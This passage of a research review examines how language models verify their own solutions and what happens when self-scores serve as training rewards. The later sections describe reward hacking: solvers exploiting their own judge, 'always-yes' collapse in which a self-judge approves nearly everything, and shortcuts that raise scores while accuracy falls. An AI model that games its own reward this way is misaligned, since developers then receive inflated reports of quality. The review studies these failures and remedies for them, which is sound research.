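Among solutions to the same question, shorter ones tend to get higher scores. Yang and colleagues measured this with the Spearman rank correlation between length and score, which is −1 if the score always falls as length increases and 0 if there is no consistent trend. The average correlation was −0.26 on MATH500, −0.34 on AMC23, −0.40 on OlympiadBench, −0.52 on the 2025 AIME, −0.58 on the 2024 AIME, and −0.42 across all five.

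Length may be a real sign of a wrong solution, because a solver that is stuck often writes more as it tries one approach after another. Yang and colleagues treat the correlation as consistent with earlier findings that shorter reasoning is often better. But the model could also have learned to penalise length itself, which would lower the score of a careful proof and raise that of a short guess.

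Shorter solutions are more accurate only up to a point. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) examined how accuracy varies with solution length before any special training and found that length mattered mainly on questions that a model sometimes gets right. On those questions, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct solutions, and it fell for solutions that were much longer or much shorter. A score that kept rising as solutions got shorter would therefore overrate the shortest ones.

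A solution's length can be a strong signal of whether it is correct, without any training. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested eight open models on five benchmarks, and length alone reached an AUROC of up to 0.965. Much of this is probably because hard questions tend to get both longer solutions and more wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that length can distinguish a right solution from a wrong one to the same question.

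The last-token score probably measures more than length. If it were only a noisy measure of length, it couldn't separate right from wrong solutions better than length does. A rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped distributions suggests that, with correlations this weak, length would need a within-question AUROC above 0.9 for the score to reach 0.72, which is unlikely. The calculation can't rule out a large contribution from length, though, especially because the average correlation may include questions that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong, which the AUROC leaves out.

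A direct test would compare each right solution only with wrong solutions to the same question that are nearly the same length. If the AUROC fell to 0.5, length would explain the score's success. If it stayed near 0.72, the score would have to depend on something other than length.

Solutions matched for length may still differ in other ways, so an experimenter could also edit the solutions. Adding a correct but unnecessary check to a right solution makes it longer without making it wrong, so the score should barely change if it is a good measure. Removing an essential step makes the solution shorter and worse, so the score should fall, at least if it is meant to measure the quality of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues report neither test.

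### A judge with the solver's blind spots

If a model treats 1 as a prime number, it will include 1 in a sum of primes and miss the error when it checks the sum. Self-checks in general carry this risk. Lu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of how models judge their own solutions and those of other models. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its reasoning about a solution and then gave a verdict. The solution came from the model itself, from another model in its family, such as a larger Qwen3, or from a model in a different family.

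Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of checking as the verifier gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted solutions that are right} - \text{share of all solutions that are right}$$

A verifier's gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution. If the solver is right 60 percent of the time and 75 percent of the accepted solutions are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

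Verification helped least when models checked their own solutions and most when they checked those of a different family. Better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the other model's solutions were more like their own. Post-training, including GRPO, also made the Qwen models accept more of their own mistakes, though it made them more useful for checking other models.

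Another possible explanation is that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Searching for phrases is a crude test, but the results suggest that a second check often adds little because the solver has already corrected the mistakes it can detect. The mistakes that remain are the ones it tends to miss.

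The last-token score has an advantage over these written checks because it is trained on labelled examples of the solver's own mistakes. On MATH500, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B is right 82.8 percent of the time, and its F1 implies that about 96 percent of the solutions it approves are right, a gain of about 13 points out of a possible 17. Training can evidently teach a model to recognise many mistakes that it would otherwise accept.

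Yang and colleagues' comparisons can't show whether a judge from a different model family would do better. All their ready-made verifiers are Qwen models, and so are both 7-billion-parameter solvers. The largest verifier did beat the score of OctoThinker-3B, the one solver from another family, but that verifier is 24 times as large as the solver, which could explain the result.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

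Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of blind spots in a trained score in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked open models factual questions and collected 16 answers to each, one generated by always choosing the most likely next token and 15 sampled at random. If all 16 were wrong and meant the same thing, they counted the mistake as self-consistent. They then tested how well several methods could tell right answers from these mistakes and, separately, from mistakes that varied between samples. One method was a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state at the last token.

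The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions. The classifiers were tested on the same kind of questions they were trained on.

| Method | Mistakes that vary | Mistakes that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Last-token classifier | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden state | 0.94 | 0.86 |

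Agreement fails almost by definition when the model repeats the same wrong answer. The last-token classifier does much better but still loses about 0.10, and using a second model recovers half of that loss. This fits another finding by Tan and colleagues, that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

The second model's size seems to matter more than its family, though. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated mistakes on one set of science questions, the solver's own classifier had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.836 with another Qwen and 0.845 with a Llama. With models of 70 or 72 billion parameters, the AUROCs were 0.869 and 0.879.

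These experiments used frozen models and short factual answers, so the loss could be smaller or larger for LaSeR in mathematics. The reported within-question AUROC can't show which, because it leaves out questions whose sampled solutions are all wrong, and a repeated mistake does the most harm on those questions. A useful test would compare the score's average on repeated wrong answers with its average on right answers to other questions of similar difficulty.

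Reasoning may make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. On MATH-500, two wrong answers by the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 51 percent of the time with reasoning and 38 percent without it. The rate rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. It also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could make on problems that were hard for the model both with and without reasoning, so the rise isn't just due to reasoning models failing on different problems. But reasoning also made mistakes rarer, which limits the overall harm.

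Althoubi's results also suggest that weighted voting helps little. None of 280 combinations of voting rule, model and benchmark beat plain majority voting after correcting for the number of comparisons. Weighting changed the answer in only 1.5 percent of cases, and the new answer was right 56.3 percent of the time. If one of the two answers is always right in such cases, weighting improves accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. None of these models had been trained with LaSeR to produce the score, so a better-trained score might help more.

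### When a self-check helps

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared self-checks with confidence measures that need no second prompt. Five models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and then graded their answers with a form of P(True). One of the simpler measures, LL-SUM, adds up the log-probabilities of the words in each option and converts the totals into probabilities. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, while TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, which a model may well have learned from its training text.

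| Model | Benchmark | Self-check AUROC | LL-SUM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.363 | 0.503 |

The same check can thus be excellent on one test and of little use on another. If someone accepts Qwen-7B's answers from the highest self-check score down, stopping when 10 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, they can accept 46 percent of its answers on ARC-Challenge but only 0.3 percent on TruthfulQA. Ranking the answers by LL-SUM instead would let them accept 12 percent on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's self-check does worse than guessing on TruthfulQA because it tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

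Results also depend on how the verification prompt is worded. On TruthfulQA, a different prompt raised the AUROC of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.548 to 0.620. The last-token score avoids this problem because it has no verification prompt. Phalod cautions that the two benchmarks differ in many ways, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that misconceptions cause the failures.

Choosing a judge from another family doesn't fully fix the problem either. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had newer models pick among eight of their own solutions to each of 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini had at least one right solution for 54.7 percent of the problems but picked a right one for only 41.9 percent. A stronger judge from a different family raised that share by 3.5 points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These changes amount to three problems gained and two lost, so they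 are only suggestive.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about videos. A weak Qwen judge gained almost nothing over majority voting, whether the candidates came from the same Qwen model or from Meta's Muse. The stronger Muse judge gained 2.8 points on Qwen's candidates and 0.8 on its own. An outside judge therefore seems to need to be capable enough and to behave differently from the model it judges.

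A developer who treats the last-token score as an independent check may count the same evidence twice. On MATH500, about 17 percent of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's wrong solutions pass the last-token check. If a second check also passes 17 percent, the share that passes both is about 3 percent when the two checks' errors are unrelated, but 17 percent when both pass the same wrong solutions. A unanimous vote with high scores can mislead for the same reason, since a single misconception could produce both. Before relying on two checks together, a developer should measure how many wrong solutions pass both.

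### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Because LaSeR's labels ignore the intermediate steps, a solution with faulty reasoning can still count as correct. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways this happens in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on outcomes. In one example, the model finds $x = -5$ instead of $x = 5$, but the question asks for $|x|$, so the final answer is still correct. In another, a confused derivation jumps to the correct $x = 1003$ without justification. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which stated the right answer to an AIME problem without any intermediate calculations.

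Training on outcomes doesn't reliably make the reasoning more meaningful. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. The causal importance of reasoning shows whether the answer depends on the written steps. The experimenters cut the reasoning off after each of its $T$ tokens and compute the probability $p_k$ that the model would give its eventual answer after only $k$ tokens:

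$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows with the difference between them. If the model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, all the $p_k$ are about the same and the measure is close to zero. The other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning, shows whether the steps lead to an answer on their own. GPT-4o-mini is given the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it, and the reasoning counts as sufficient if the resulting answers match.

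Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks, including geometry, matrix manipulation and puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. After training, the written reasoning had little effect on the answer in 18 tasks, where causal importance was below 0.1. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

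Yu and colleagues didn't test LaSeR, and competition mathematics may depend more on written steps than many of these tasks do. But LaSeR's score is trained on the same kind of label, so its training doesn't specifically reward detecting a faulty step. The model can still learn to give lower scores to solutions with gaps, because gaps often lead to wrong answers. When the answer is easy to guess, though, a solution with gaps could get a high score that still matches its label.

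Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve the reasoning itself. A small amount of supervised training on good examples before reinforcement learning raised both causal importance and sufficiency. Adding rewards for these two measures also raised them, without reducing accuracy. Either method could be combined with LaSeR, but the score's labels would still depend only on the answer.

One could test whether the last-token score responds to reasoning at all by inserting a false step into a correct solution and leaving the final answer unchanged. If the score reflects the reasoning, it should fall. Until someone runs this test, a high score is evidence only that the final answer is right. A user who needs correct steps, such as a teacher showing a solution to students, needs a process reward model or a person to check them.

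## Using the score as the reward in training

A score that separates right solutions from wrong ones could also help train the solver. A developer could add the last-token score to the reward from the answer-checking program, train the solver on the score alone while still training the score on true labels, or use no labels at all. Adding the score with a small weight seems safe in mathematics, but relying on it more has so far led to collapse.

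### Adding the score to the checker's reward

In the last phase of LaSeR, Yang and colleagues compute two GRPO advantages for each solution $i$, one from the checker's reward $r_v$ and one from the last-token score $r_s$. They then take a weighted average:

$$\hat A_i = (1-\tau)\,\frac{r_v^i - \mathrm{mean}(r_v)}{\mathrm{std}(r_v)} + \tau\,\frac{r_s^i - \mathrm{mean}(r_s)}{\mathrm{std}(r_s)}, \qquad \tau = 0.1$$

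They hope to benefit from the finer distinctions the score can make, since the checker gives all right solutions the same reward. The checker also sometimes rejects a right answer in a complicated format, and they hope the score might partly correct this mistake.

Here is the formula applied to a group of four solutions:

| Solution | Checker's reward | Score | Advantage from checker | Advantage from score | Mixed advantage |
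|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.10 | +1.01 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −0.37 | +0.86 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | −1.00 | +0.73 | −0.83 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.46 | −1.05 |

Training now favours A slightly over B. The score reduces C's penalty from −1 to −0.83, but training still makes C less likely, even if C is right and the checker misread its format.

With LaSeR's groups of eight solutions, the score can never reverse the checker's judgement if the group contains both rewards. The checker's mildest penalty is −0.38, or −0.34 after weighting, for a wrong solution when only one of the eight is right. The largest possible advantage from the score is 2.65, or 0.26 after weighting. A reversal would be possible only in a group of more than ten solutions.

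The score has more influence when the checker gives all eight solutions the same reward. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but the score still provides one, because the mixed advantage is then a tenth of the score's advantage. If the checker wrongly rejects the only right answer, a high score can still make that answer more likely, but it can also make a wrong answer more likely. If all eight are right, training favours the highest-scoring ones, which tend to be shorter.

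Yang and colleagues limit noise by setting $\tau$ to 0 for any group whose scores have a standard deviation below 0.1. Without this filter, practically equal scores such as 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 would become advantages from −1.34 to +1.34, because they would be divided by their tiny standard deviation.

The benefit of mixing is uncertain. LaSeR's average solving accuracy was 0.1 to 1.6 points higher with mixing, a difference that could be due to chance. On general reasoning questions, mixing made the solver worse, so LaSeR left it out of those runs. LaSeR attributes the harm to noise in the score, whose F1 during that training was only 65 to 70 percent.

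Finer rewards help only if the distinctions they make are accurate. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) tested five ways of adding a score for individual tokens to GRPO, and all five scored lower on the 2025 AIME than GRPO with outcome rewards alone. One version of the token score had an AUROC of only 0.588 across all solutions, so much of the added detail was probably noise. The result is a reason for caution about finer rewards in general, but it does not test LaSeR, whose last-token score is more accurate in mathematics and gives one number per solution.

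A developer can also train a model to judge its own solutions without using the verdicts to reward those solutions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a large model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a verification phase that starts when the solver stops improving. The model judges its solutions, and the training ties the influence of these judgements to the quality of the solutions, to discourage shortcuts. The report credits this phase with faster training and better solutions. This approach is closer to LaSeR's loss on the score than to its mixed advantages.

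### Training on the score alone

Yang and colleagues also tried computing the solver's advantages from the score alone, while still using the checker's labels to train the score. They started from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B after 200 steps of LaSeR, when the score's balanced F1 was about 79. Training collapsed after about 60 more steps. In the main experiment, which put 90 percent of the weight on the checker, the same solver trained to step 500.

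This result comes from a single run on one model, and the paper doesn't describe the solutions after the collapse. Still, an F1 of 79 overstates how well the score can guide training, because GRPO only compares solutions to the same question. The within-question AUROC was 0.72 at the end of the main run, which means a wrong solution outscored a right one in more than a quarter of pairs.

As with noisy labels, systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a solver can answer a type of question in two ways. A careful derivation is right 80 percent of the time and scores 0.7 on average, while a confident shortcut is right 30 percent of the time and scores 0.8. Training on the score makes the shortcut more common. If the solver switches entirely from the derivation to the shortcut, its average score rises by 0.1 and its accuracy falls by 50 percentage points.

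The labels should then lower the shortcut's score, but only after the solver has started using the shortcut. By the time the score has adjusted, the solver may have found another weakness. The small weight on the score loss may also slow this adjustment.

Another problem is that the model uses the same weights to generate solutions and to score them, so an update that makes some solutions more likely also changes the hidden states from which the model computes the score. The score can therefore change, even though the software treats it as a fixed number when computing the advantages.

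### Separating the two problems

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured both effects in models that can generate and interpret images. Their reward was also a one-token score, the logit of "Yes" when the model judged whether its image matched the prompt. Unlike the last-token score, it was not trained on true labels.

In one version, the judge used the same weights as the generator, so it changed during training. In the other, it used a frozen copy of the original weights. Both versions trained with GRPO, and neither let the update raise the score directly. Chen and Pan ran each version five times and measured quality with an outside panel of three image-scoring models.

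With the frozen judge, the model's own score rose in every run while the panel's score fell. Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, dropped by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared judge. So most of the drop occurred even when the judge couldn't change, because the generator produced images that the judge overrated. These images weren't visibly broken, but in one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer.

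Sharing the weights also made the judge worse at telling good images from bad. On a fixed set of both, the frozen judge's AUROC stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630. But the frozen judge's rank correlation with the panel on new images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and less each time.

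LaSeR's score should be less prone to both problems, because training updates it at every step using true labels for new solutions. This makes the collapse after 60 steps more surprising. Training with a frozen last-token score would help show whether the solver exploited errors already in the score or the updates made the score worse.

### Rewards without labels

If training needed no labels, a model could train on problems nobody has solved. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies five rewards computed from the model's own outputs, without an answer key. Four measure how confident the model is in its text. The fifth, the majority-voting reward, gives 1 to every solution whose answer is the most common in its group and 0 to the others.

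Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If each round of training fully reached the optimum for a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the new probability would be

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.40 would grow to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. Real updates move the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 as long as that answer stays the same and each update makes progress. On four mathematics problems, this probability rose from between 7 and 15 percent to at least 98.5 percent in 50 steps.

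This process, called sharpening, can improve a model whose most likely answers are usually right. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and at first the majority-voting reward worked as well as true labels. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of solutions and KL penalty for all five rewards, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. For the majority-voting reward, a KL penalty delayed the decline by only about 40 steps.

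The failure took a different form with each reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole text, answers became very short, because every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Sharpening rarely corrected mistakes when the model was trained on one problem at a time. In 25 separate runs, each on a different problem, training changed two answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong when the model always chose its most likely next token. For the other 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference.

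The starting model largely determined how long training lasted. The table lists the step at which fewer than 1 percent of the majority-voting rewards still matched the true ones. The last column gives each model's gain on the 2024 AIME from separate training with true labels. All of these models are small, and the test is now largely too easy for the strongest models.

| Starting model | Step of collapse without labels | Gain with true labels, in points |
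|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 |

He and colleagues propose using the collapse step to predict, with little compute, which models will benefit from ordinary RLVR. The ordering is impressive, but five of the seven models are from the Qwen family, so it may partly reflect differences between families. Some reported gains from confidence-based rewards may also come from data contamination, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). A model that had already seen the test problems would be confident and right about them, so sharpening would look like better reasoning.

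Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems where almost every majority answer was wrong even slightly improved performance on other problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small dataset changes the model only locally, and they recommend label-free rewards mainly for adapting a model to a small set of test problems.

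These experiments don't include a last-token score, which must be trained on labelled problems before it can serve as a reward. Once trained, the score would have an advantage over majority voting, because it could favour a correct answer that only a minority of the solutions reach. But if training continued without labels, it would reinforce the highest-scoring solutions whether or not they were correct. This looks risky because LaSeR's score-only run collapsed even though it had labels throughout.

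### A judge that approves everything

Written verdicts can work as a reward that needs no labels when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, such as making 24 from the numbers 3, 5 and 9 with 5 × 3 + 9. Two small Qwen3 models wrote expressions and judged them in a second prompt. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the solver exploiting its judge. The accuracy of the verdicts then recovered, and the share of correct expressions rose throughout. However, the smaller base model learned with only one of two verification prompts, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both.

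Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, got a much worse result on a task with less clear-cut checks. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points without a certain word. Another model turned each prompt into a checklist. Command R7B then judged its own responses against each item, and the share of items it approved determined the reward. Within 400 steps, Command R7B's score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check.

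Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, because the judge comes to approve almost everything. They name two causes:

- **Correlated priors:** The responses that the model finds easiest to write are also those it is most likely to overrate.
- **Gradient coupling:** With shared weights, the reward can rise because the responses improve or because the judge becomes more lenient, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

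Their remedy has three parts. The model judges each item several times to reduce noise. It is also trained to judge, using examples with known labels and its own recent responses, which it labels itself when its repeated verdicts mostly agree. A penalty discourages "yes" verdicts on responses that failed at least one item. The table compares the results on IFEval.

| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval, percent |
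|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
| The model itself, without the remedy | 400 | 55.1 |
| The model itself, with labelled examples, 3 verdicts per item and a strong penalty | 100 | 74.8 |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6 |
| The same with labelled examples and recent responses | 100 | 76.3 |
| The same with 8 verdicts per item | 100 | 77.0 |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8 |
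| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0 |
| A rule-based program | 200 | 87.2 |

The best self-judging run gained 3.1 points, far less than the runs with stronger external judges, but it was also shorter. Differences of a point or less between the settings could be noise on a test of this size. The runs with the remedy ended after 100 steps, so they don't show whether it would still prevent collapse at step 400. The frozen copy avoided collapse but brought no gain, so the judge had to be more accurate than the starting model as well as stable.

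LaSeR already contains much of this remedy. Its loss uses true labels for every current solution and pulls the scores of wrong solutions towards 0, which discourages the model from approving everything. GRPO also gives solutions no extra advantage when the scores of all solutions in a group rise equally. Always-yes collapse is therefore unlikely to explain LaSeR's score-only failure, and the exploitation of systematic errors seems more plausible. If the labels stopped, though, nothing in LaSeR's loss would keep the score from becoming too lenient.

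A few outside judgements may be enough to prevent this. Chen and Pan let their judge change with the generator for 250 steps and then froze it. The external panel then scored about one image in 16, mostly when the frozen judge and a still-changing copy began to disagree. The method also judged noisy versions of each image, and it gave better results than having an external judge score every image. For LaSeR, the equivalent would be to freeze a trained score and have a checker or a person grade about 64 of the 1,024 solutions in each step. Neither team has tested this on a language model's solutions.
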